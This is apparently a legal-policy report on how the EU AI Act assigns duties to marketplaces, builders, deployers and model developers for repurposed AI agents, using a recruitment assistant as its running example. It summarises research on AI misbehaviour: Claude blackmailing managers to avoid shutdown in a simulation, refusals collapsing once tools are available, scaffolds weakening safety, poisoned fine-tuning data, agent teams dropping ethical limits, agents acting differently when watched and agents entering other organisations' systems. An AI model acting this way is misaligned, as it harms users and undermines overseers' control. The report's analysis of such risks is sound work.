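The best argument for a stronger duty is that some useful checks take little work. A marketplace already has an account for each publisher, a description of each agent and, often, a technical record of what the agent connects to. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should allocate responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They don't discuss agent marketplaces, but by these criteria a marketplace should be responsible for publishers' identities and the accuracy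 of listings, because it controls both.

A marketplace knows little about how an agent behaves. It doesn't see how the developer trained the model, or which vacancies and applicants an employer will use the agent for. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that even a thorough examination of a skill can't reveal faults in the software that runs it, such as a permission check that takes effect only after the action it was supposed to prevent. A law requiring marketplaces to guarantee that agents are safe would make them promise something they can't verify.

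The cost of review would also favour large stores. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of ClawHub's 49,592 skills, a single round would take nearly 25,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year, and every update would need another review. A large technology company could afford this, but a volunteer project would probably close or accept only well-known publishers, and small builders would then depend on a few big stores. But exempting small catalogues altogether, as Articles 30 to 32 of the DSA do, is hard to justify when a harmful skill can do as much damage from a small catalogue as from a large one.

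A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. The law could require every marketplace, before listing an agent, to verify the publisher's identity and ask which uses on the AI Act's high-risk list the agent is for. If the publisher selected any, the marketplace would ask for the declaration of conformity and look up the agent's entry in the EU database of high-risk systems. If the publisher selected none, the listing would state that the agent is not for those uses. Software could do most of these checks, and the same form would suit both small catalogues and large stores.

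Publishers could lie on the form, but a false answer would give an authority simple evidence against them. The form would most help honest firms that don't know the law. A small firm that ticked "recruitment" would learn, before it sold anything, that it had become a provider. The form would also help the original developer of a general-purpose agent exclude high-risk uses consistently, because a marketplace listing is part of the developer's sales material.

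Showing permissions is harder because there is no common format. Nannini and colleagues think a provider's basic task is to exhaustively list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A listing could include a short version. Nugteren suggests that independent certifiers could verify which tools an agent can use, how autonomous it is and how it handles data, and wants agents to have identifiers that others can check. Nugteren adds that the technology is at an early stage and recommends pilots before anyone writes it into rules. Until then, marketplaces could at least display what publishers declare and automatically compare it with the connections the agent requests.

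After listing an agent, a marketplace's most valuable duty would be to remain able to contact everyone who has installed it. The GPSR's recall rules already rely on marketplaces being able to contact buyers. For downloaded agents and skills, this may mean requiring an account or building warnings into the installation software, which reduces privacy. That seems acceptable for an agent that can send email or spend money, but less so for one that only formats text.

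### What the recruitment assistant's listing should have shown

A useful listing for the recruitment assistant in 2028 would have contained:

- the small firm's name and address;
- its purpose, scoring job applicants, with a statement that this is a high-risk use;
- the CE marking, the declaration of conformity and the entry in the EU database;
- the instructions for use, including the kinds of CV that the assistant reads badly;
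- its permissions, above all that it reads every application and sends rejections without a person's approval.

If the marking and the declaration were missing, the small firm failed first, because as the provider it had to produce both. If the marketplace sold or delivered the assistant, it failed too, because the description alone showed that the assistant was a recruitment system, and Article 24 forbade the marketplace to supply such a system without checking for the marking and the declaration. If the marketplace merely linked to the firm's website, it had no duty to check beforehand and would be at fault only if it left the listing up after learning of the problem. The developer of the original office agent had no part in the listing.

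No rule clearly requires a marketplace to display the permissions, however. The firm has to explain in its instructions how humans can oversee the assistant, but the employer may read these only after buying it, if at all. Displaying the permissions might have helped the rejected applicant more than the CE marking, because an employer who read "sends rejections without approval" before buying could have asked the firm to restore the confirmation step or chosen another product.

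## Do safety tests of the original agent still hold after it is repurposed?

The bicycle shop that fits a motor can still rely on the maker's tests of parts the motor doesn't affect, such as the bell. The small recruitment firm usually can't rely on the developer's safety tests of the model and the office agent in the same way, because a few new tools or a page of instructions can change an agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the change itself.

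### The legal words closest to alignment

Many safety tests look for alignment, which for an agent means pursuing the user's aims within acceptable limits. If a recruiter asks for five suitable candidates by Friday, an aligned assistant finds them without inventing qualifications, opening other people's files or marking down older applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require agents to behave as people expect. It relies on substitutes, mainly in three articles:

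| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life |
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluation of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave, in order to find and reduce systemic risks |

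Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are poorly suited to assessing agents. Accuracy can only be measured against a standard for right and wrong answers, which many agents' tasks lack. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Consistency doesn't solve the problem, because assessors typically measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. A recruitment assistant can also be consistent while always marking down applicants who ask for part-time hours.

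Accuracy also doesn't measure how an agent reaches its result. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal in a simulated company. Claude read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It had identified its goal correctly, but no reasonable user would have wanted it to use blackmail.

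Their criticism goes slightly too far for recruitment, because some parts of the job have right answers. The small firm can measure how often its assistant misreads the date of a degree, and Article 15 requires it to declare its accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. But an employer may read "99% accurate" and assume that the figure measures how well the assistant chooses candidates.

Robustness fits better because it concerns how stable an agent's behaviour is when conditions change. Article 9 is more useful still because it requires the provider to test a high-risk system before supplying it, against metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. Tests of how well an office agent manages calendars can't meet this requirement for a recruitment assistant. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft technical standard for Article 9 also requires providers to consider how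 autonomous and adaptive a system is in use.

The small firm therefore takes on a duty to test when it becomes the provider. The more the developer's earlier results apply to the new agent, the more the firm can learn from them.

### From conversation to action

Developers have mostly tested whether their models refuse harmful requests in conversation. Researchers have since compared these refusals with what the same models do when they have tools.

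Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests from a public test set to eight models that anyone can download. Each model first answered in ordinary conversation. The researchers then added instructions written for an agent. Next they showed the model the relevant tools but still asked for an answer in words, and finally they ordered it to act. Three of the models refused these shares of the requests:

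| Model | Conversation | Agent-style instructions | Tools visible | Order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first step to the last. The agent-style instructions alone made little difference, but refusals fell as soon as the tools were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used another AI model to judge the conversations but counted tool calls directly, though that difference could hardly explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

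*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five downloadable models. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and each request appeared both in conversation and in matching versions that offered tools. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer. The model with the lowest figure, Command R 7B, used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. A model can do well on such a test because it seldom uses tools, which would also make it a poor agent.

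Once a model has tools, the builder's instructions can greatly affect how safely it uses them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 in six regulated fields, including employment, and analysed 17,420 runs. In most runs, a user asked for something forbidden, often with a trick to get round the model's safeguards. The instructions came in three versions: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that urged it to use its tools proactively. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points between versions, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety reminder but in only 16% with the encouragement to use tools. If the small firm tells its assistant to process every application without asking questions, its instructions are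 close to the version that encouraged tool use.

Some of these results are reassuring. In the employment scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs with neutral instructions, though the six models averaged 56%. The safety reminder improved every model's rate and brought Claude's to 95% across all fields. However, Claude led mainly because it used no tools at all in 74% of its neutral runs. In runs where tools were used, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These low rates partly reflect the test's design, because in most fields any call to a tool that fetched sensitive data counted as forbidden.

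All three studies concern people who ask for something harmful. An employer who wants a shortlist isn't doing that, so the results apply to the recruitment assistant mainly when somebody tries to misuse it. But they show that the small firm can't use the model's responses in conversation to predict what the assistant will do with its tools.

### The same model in different software

The rest of the software around a model can also change its behaviour. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to each of four GPT models alone and to the same model inside five scientific agents. They tried each request three times and counted it as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. For plainly worded requests, the success rate was 2% with GPT-5.2 alone, 20% with it inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72%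 inside DrugAgent.

In other combinations, the model's safety carried over for plainly worded requests. An agent called STELLA did not raise the rate for these requests with any of the four models, and none of the five agents raised it for the newest model, GPT-6-Luna. But the agents did make GPT-6-Luna less safe when Lee and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which rewords a request in light of the model's earlier answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone, but on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside one of the agents. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

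With only 50 requests, a single request changes the result by two percentage points, so small changes mean little. The large ones are hard to dismiss, but Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of the software caused them. They also found large changes in the other direction, such as an agent called CACTUS that cut the success rate of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%. A builder who knows only the model's results therefore can't tell whether its own agent will be more or less dangerous.

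Builders can also use this sensitivity to make agents safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who improved safety by 79.4% through an automated search for safe ways to organise several agents. The developer's tests may therefore understate how safe a carefully built agent can be.

### Tests that look like real hiring

For the recruitment assistant, fairness on ordinary requests matters more than refusing harmful ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested hiring decisions by several open models and by commercial ones, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. A simple instruction not to discriminate, which had appeared to remove bias in earlier controlled tests, failed once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule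 to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by race or gender, by up to 12%.

The models are now old, so the figure may be out of date. But the details that made the instruction fail are ones each employer adds itself. The small firm could test its assistant thoroughly on invented vacancies, find no bias and still sell a product that discriminates at a particular company. The firm's test results may apply no better to its customers than the developer's results applied to the firm.

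One remedy did work in the realistic tests. The researchers neutralised the patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. This typically reduced the bias to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm renting the model over the internet doesn't have. So even if the small firm discovered the bias, it couldn't use the most reliable remedy. The developer could, but may never have tested the model for hiring.

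### A little extra training

If the small firm fine-tunes the model on past applications, checking the training data may not be enough to keep it safe. In experiments with small models, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training examples could have little effect on their own but a strong effect once mixed with clean data.

In a harmless version of the experiment, the researchers trained models on 600 examples with outdated bird names. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share above 70%, but only when the question mentioned a particular person's name. In a more worrying experiment, clean data raised the share of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16%, again only under particular instructions.

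A firm could miss such an effect if it examines a new batch of data, or trains a trial model on it, without including the other data. Ordinary tests of the finished model could also miss it if they never include the cue that triggers it. Clarke and colleagues built their datasets to study the effect, so it isn't clear how often business records would produce it by accident. Still, the firm would have to check the data and also test the model after fine-tuning. The developer would normally remain the model's provider, because such a small fine-tune is far below the one-third compute threshold, but the developer's published tests would cover only the model as it was before the firm fine-tuned it.

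### From one agent to a team

The small firm might later split the assistant's work between several agents, with one reading CVs, another scoring them and a third writing to applicants. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 consulting and software tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The teams achieved more for the business but followed ethical rules less well. Agents given a narrow part of the job tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole job.

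*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause using five Claude models. In one task, the researchers asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but meeting both requirements was impossible with the patients in the data. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

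With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well, and so is a team's good result on a different task.

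Part of the sepsis gap reflects a different trade-off, because software that treats fewer patients costs less, and low cost was a stated goal. But the teams were also less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, though they explained the news task less well. Agents often kept to their own part of the job even when they saw a problem elsewhere.

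Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may work less well with other models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource such as a calendar or a budget. It compared separate agents with a single agent that served everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in every setting. In one setting, a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. When information about a patient arrived over several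 calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 93% of cases as a single agent but only 57% as separate agents that could message each other.

Better instructions raised the success rate of separate Claude Opus 5 agents across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But Paliskara and colleagues found that each setting needed its own remedy. Their results mostly concern poor coordination, although some agents also overrode each other's actions or made false claims. A recruitment assistant that arranges interviews with applicants' personal agents could have the same problems, and the small firm can't test it with every agent an applicant might use.

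### What companies publish about their tests

If tests of the model are a poor guide, a firm that wants to build on an agent needs tests of the agent itself, but few companies publish them. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index. They found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and found documented outside tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

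The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model, and none is the kind of business platform a small firm would typically use to build a product. For the 13 business platforms, two thirds of the safety-related entries were empty. The index relies on public documents, so some companies may have run tests they didn't publish, but unpublished tests don't help a firm compare agents before buying one.

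On HubSpot's Breeze, a typical business platform, customers create agents by filling in templates. An outside company tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither the platform nor its customer fully controls.

### Who can run which test

The tests can be divided into those of the model and those of the rest of the agent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers and not the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the app's other components had elicited the material.

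In the running example, the developer has the model's weights and the most expertise. The small firm controls the assistant's instructions and tools. Only the employer has the real vacancies, files and applicants. The table shows who could run the main tests in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, assuming the model has systemic risk.

| Test | Who could run it | Who must run it | Is anyone both able and obliged? |
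|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model help with large-scale cyberattacks or escape human control? | Developer | Developer (Article 55) | Yes |
| Does the original office agent stay within acceptable limits in everyday work? | Developer | Nobody, because the agent is not high-risk | **No** |
| Does something inside the model cause unfair rankings? | Developer | Nobody, unless the unfairness amounts to a systemic risk | **No** |
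| Does the finished assistant score invented applications fairly? | Small firm | Small firm (Articles 9, 10 and 15) | Yes |
| Does the assistant ignore commands hidden in CVs and leave stray passwords alone? | Small firm | Small firm (Articles 9 and 15) | Yes |
| Do these results still hold after the developer replaces the model? | Small firm, if it can try the new version first | Small firm | Only with the developer's help |
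| Does the assistant work fairly with this employer's vacancies, files and permissions? | Employer | Nobody specifically, before use begins | **No** |
| Does the assistant behave well alongside other companies' agents? | The companies together | Small firm, for foreseeable interactions | **No** |

The developer's duty to give the small firm technical access helps with some of these tests, but it doesn't require the developer to run any. The gap in the employer's duties as deployer may matter most. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer's only duties relevant to an agent's performance concern logging and monitoring. Yet the deployer decides which tools the agent can use, what it may do without permission and where it runs. An employer could give the assistant access to its whole personnel archive without first checking how this affects the rankings.

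### Should whoever controls a layer test it?

Reed and colleagues would assign responsibility partly according to who has control, and Nugteren would divide testing according to what each party can see. For safety tests, this would mean the developer tests the model, the small firm tests the instructions and tools, and the employer tests its own settings. Whoever finds a fault can then usually correct it. This division can also avoid duplicated work, because if a developer checked its model for common forms of hiring bias, thousands of builders could start from the same results.

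The main objection is that failures can arise from combining components. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of plainly worded requests, and DrugAgent can't answer any without a model. Together, they gave harmful answers to 72%. Testing them separately could have missed this danger. The Claude teams had a similar weakness, because each agent looked after its own part and nobody checked whether the finished software was safe.

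This is a good reason not to rely on separate tests alone, but control can still be the basis for deciding who tests what. The small firm controls the combination because it chose the model, the tools and the instructions, and it can test the finished assistant from the outside without seeing the model's weights. Product safety law already treats physical goods this way, by making the maker of the final product answer for the parts it bought.

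The firm's tests would be more informative if it ran the same requests on the bare model. Lee and colleagues recommend this comparison because it shows whether a weakness was already in the model or appeared only in the finished agent. It would also give the firm specific evidence to take to the developer. Lee and colleagues also say builders should repeat their tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or way of coordinating steps changes. For a firm that revises its instructions every month, this is practical only if most of the tests run automatically.

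The firm can also partly close the gap on the employer's side. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, so the firm could include a short test in them. Before connecting the assistant to a real vacancy, the employer would run a set of invented applications through its own set-up and compare the scores with the firm's reference results. It would repeat the test after changing the assistant's permissions. Some employers would skip the test or choose a competitor's product that doesn't require it, so a legal duty to test would work better than relying on each firm's instructions.

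Even a well-designed test can mislead if the agent recognises it as a test. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring but behave differently otherwise. Invented applications used in tests should therefore look as much like real ones as possible, including untidy layouts and missing dates.

Even with these measures, the firm cannot test its assistant with agents that other companies have yet to build, but it can limit what the assistant may exchange with them. For example, the assistant could send an applicant's agent a list of free interview times and accept only one of those times in reply. The firm would then have far fewer interactions to test, though applicants with more complicated requests would have to contact a person.

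## Who must watch the agent in use, and what do deployers and private users owe?

The small firm finishes its tests before an employer uses the recruitment assistant for a real vacancy, so the employer is usually the first to see whom the assistant rejects. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties, which apply to recruitment from 2 December 2027.

### What the employer must do

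Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the employer must follow the firm's instructions for use. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a trainee who can't overrule the shortlist isn't enough. It must make sure that any input it controls, such as the job description, is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If its own staff can apply, it must tell those staff and their representatives before using the system.

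The employer has to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of the monitoring depends largely on what the small firm wrote. If the firm told employers to compare shortlisting rates for men and women every month, the employer must do so. If the firm only recommended checking the results regularly, the employer can comply by glancing at a few shortlists.

If the employer has reason to think that the assistant may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suspension is only realistic if somebody can still do the work, because an employer that no longer has anyone to read applications will be tempted to decide that the risk isn't serious.

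### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A town council must therefore carry out the assessment before it uses the recruitment assistant, but a supermarket chain need not, even if it has far more applicants.

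The council has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the assistant, whom this will affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the assistant and how the council will handle complaints if something goes wrong. It then sends the result to the market surveillance authority. The council must update the assessment if it considers that any of these details have changed, which could happen often with an agent whose permissions are easy to extend.

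In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which the AI Office had developed with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to Uuk, an accompanying draft notice explains which deployers the duty covers, when they must assess and how their assessment relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. FRA had asked for clear and consistent guidance.

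The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but a council could copy in an assessment of its old personnel database without considering what changes when an agent sends rejections by itself. The council can also complete the assessment without running any test applications through the assistant.

### Private users

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. A mother who uses the office agent to rank applicants to be her children's nanny is recruiting, but she has none of the duties in Article 26. The exclusion does not cover a personnel officer who pastes CVs into her private account, because the work is professional no matter who pays for the account.

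It is less clear whether the mother could become a provider. Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party" that gives an agent a high-risk purpose, and Article 2(10) exempts private users only from the obligations of *deployers*. Read literally, these provisions would require her to carry out a conformity assessment. No authority is likely to insist on one, and the General Product Safety Regulation exempts consumers who alter a product for their own use. A court would probably exempt her under the AI Act too, but the Commission could remove the doubt with a sentence in its guidelines on Article 25.

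The exclusion matters more when a private use is dangerous. If a man tells a household agent to work out his father's medicine doses and reorder the tablets, the AI Act doesn't require him to supervise the agent, keep logs or tell anyone if it doubles a dose. If he used an agent to break into a neighbour's email, criminal law would apply, but he would still have no duties under the Act.

The remaining duties fall on companies. In the CERRE paper *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) read the EU's general market surveillance rules as covering every AI system within the Act's scope. On their reading, a provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk, even if it is not classed as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model must also report serious incidents if the model has systemic risk. But neither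 company can report a wrong dose it never hears about, and the only witness has no duty to tell them. Providers could at least add a button to the agent for reporting dangerous behaviour.

If the man publishes his altered agent for others to use, he may no longer be a private user. If he supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, he can become a provider, just as a company can.

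### When staff gradually start using a general assistant

Many employers will license a general assistant for all staff and never buy one for recruitment, but some personnel staff will start using it on applications. Schnurr describes a company where staff still screen and rank candidates themselves but have the assistant summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. In a second case, university teachers use an assistant to draft assignments and exam questions from their course materials. It also writes sample solutions, which the teachers use when marking by hand.

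If such use changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the company or university becomes a provider. Schnurr considers both cases unclear. Annex III includes systems for analysing job applications, evaluating candidates and evaluating learning outcomes, so much depends on how far the assistant contributes to one of these. The most plausible answers under the present wording are:

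| What staff ask the assistant to do | How it could affect someone | High-risk use? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a CV that the recruiter also reads | Little, because the recruiter can spot an omission | Probably not |
| Summarise 200 CVs that nobody else reads | An omission can cost an applicant the job | Probably |
| Compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees | The choice of criteria favours some candidates | Unclear |
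| Name the five best candidates | The rest may get no attention | Yes |
| Draft exam questions that the teacher checks | All students get the same questions | Probably not |
| Write sample solutions for marking by hand | A wrong solution can lower the marks of students who were right | Unclear |
| Suggest a mark for each answer | The teacher may simply accept it | Yes |

The first two requests differ only in whether a recruiter opens the CVs afterwards. The Act's exception for preparatory tasks might apply to the milder uses, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and comparing candidates' abilities may well be profiling.

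Suppose 20,000 employers license the same assistant, and personnel staff at a quarter of them use it to summarise or compare CVs. If a small contribution is enough to make an employer a provider, 5,000 of them are providers. Each would have to document and assess the same software, which none of them can inspect, and most wouldn't know they had to.

If only a large contribution counts, none of the 5,000 is a provider. They don't have a deployer's duties either, because Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. The assistant's developer has no high-risk duties if it has clearly excluded recruitment. Yet if the assistant describes careers with gaps slightly less favourably, the same applicant could be at a disadvantage with thousands of employers, none of which would have to look for the pattern.

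The best threshold is probably whether staff let the assistant's output decide whose application gets proper attention, and whether managers know this or ought to. But any threshold is unsatisfactory while crossing it brings all the provider's duties and staying below it brings none. A middle level would work better, where employers that use a general assistant on applications could owe the deployer's duties, such as oversight, logs and informing applicants, without a conformity assessment. This would require an amendment, since guidelines can't create duties. Schnurr makes a more modest request for guidance on gradual use by staff, and on when a general-purpose system can serve a high-risk area without becoming high-risk itself.

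### How a warning sign travels

Suppose that in 2028 a recruiter notices that the recruitment assistant rarely shortlists people who ask for part-time hours. It shortlists a fifth of all applicants, but only one of the 20 who asked for part-time hours this year. If the assistant treated them like everyone else, a result this low would still occur about 7% of the time, so the recruiter can't be sure that anything is wrong. The small firm could be sure if 50 of its customers had the same experience, because the assistant would then have shortlisted 50 of 1,000 such applicants instead of about 200, which chance can't explain.

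Article 72 requires the firm to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance, including such observations, throughout the assistant's lifetime. The firm must follow a plan that forms part of the assistant's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amended Act requires only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules on recruitment apply.

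Most of the data must come from employers, who have to inform the firm "where relevant". Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't explain when information is relevant, how much the employer must share or who may see the logs. They suggest that providers specify this in the instructions for use. The small firm could ask for monthly counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates in each group, so that employers don't have to share any CVs.

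If the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, it is a serious incident. The employer must immediately inform the firm, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the firm must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it finds a link to the assistant or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

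The firm must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the assistant during the investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An agent that updates its own notes after every vacancy may destroy evidence by continuing to work, so the firm should first save a copy of the agent's notes, instructions and logs.

The fault may lie in the model, in which case the warning needs to go further.

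| From | To | What the Act requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Small firm | Relevant performance data; serious incidents immediately | A definition of relevant data |
| Small firm | National authority | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most | A clear point at which a statistical pattern becomes an incident |
| Employer or small firm | Model developer | Nothing specific | A duty to report incidents |
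| Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents without undue delay, if the model has systemic risk | Any such duty for other models |
| Model developer | Other companies that use the model | Nothing specific | A duty to warn them |

Meyers and colleagues find the last gap particularly problematic, because a developer could learn of a fault from one customer while other companies keep building on the same model unaware. The small firm is slightly better placed, because the developer also supplied the original office agent and must help the firm, which is now the provider. A company that only rents the model would need a contract that entitles it to warnings about such faults.

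Schnurr points out that the small firm has no direct duty to tell the developer about the repurposing. The developer may therefore not know that the firm exists. If it discovers that the agent confuses the columns of some CVs, it can't warn a recruitment firm it has never heard of. The EU database of high-risk systems could solve this if firms had to name the agent and model in a new system when they registered it, and the database then notified the providers of both.

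### Should developers watch their customers?

Schnurr also leaves open whether the original provider must look for modifications. Meyers and colleagues note that a developer that offers its model over the internet can monitor how customers use it and block some uses. But Schnurr doubts that a developer with a large customer base could monitor every use, and even one with few customers may see little of how they use its system. For example, a developer can't tell from a request to rate a text from one to ten that the text is a job application.

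Customers have good reasons to object to being watched. The small firm's instructions may be its most valuable asset, and the developer may sell a competing recruitment agent. Data protection law is a further obstacle, because the employer passes on applicants' data for the assistant to process, and a developer that examined the data for its own checks would need a separate legal basis. Private users have even stronger reasons to object, since a household agent may read their bank statements and doctors' letters.

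These objections are strong against employees reading conversations but weaker against automated checks of account settings. Such a check can detect that the agent is connected to software where employers keep job applications, which suggests recruitment, without anyone opening a CV. Suppose the check covers 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 use the agent for recruitment. If it identifies 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the developer would send 2,700 correct notices and 970 mistaken ones. That many mistakes would be acceptable for an email explaining that the customer may have become a provider, but not for cutting off access.

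Once a developer has released its model's weights, it can only publish warnings and provide an address for reports. Requiring it to monitor all use would in effect forbid such releases, and some employers choose these models to keep applicants' data in-house. A duty to look for repurposing should therefore cover only use the developer can already see. Careless customers could avoid this scrutiny by switching to a downloadable model, but they would still have their own duties as providers.

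### Who supervises whom

In the running example, a national authority supervises the small firm and the employer, while the AI Office supervises the model's developer. If the authority can't finish investigating the assistant because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

The arrangement changes if the employer buys a recruitment agent from the model's own developer. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises providers whose system and model come from the same company or group. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and many systems of financial institutions. A national authority still supervises the employer.

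The developer then reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the developer or its representative is based. If the agent rejects someone in Portugal and the representative is in Ireland, the developer's report goes to the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority has to rely on the employer's report, unless the AI Office also chooses to inform it.

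The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order companies to preserve data and appoint outside experts. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines and daily penalties. A national authority with good reason to suspect one of these providers may ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and an office agent can reject many applicants during that time.

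Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments will pay for the expertise that supervision requires. Concentrating cases in the AI Office eases the need for expertise, because the same staff can examine a model and the agent its developer builds on it. But most repurposed agents fall outside this arrangement because national authorities supervise them.

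### The first questions to developers

The AI Office has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, it can request documents, evaluate models and require measures up to restriction or recall. The Commission began by demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August.

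In October, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents entered other organisations' systems. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

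In November, the Commission asked both companies for more detail about their incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are correct, a developer could have full access to its agents' activity and still miss a dangerous plan. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg, formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

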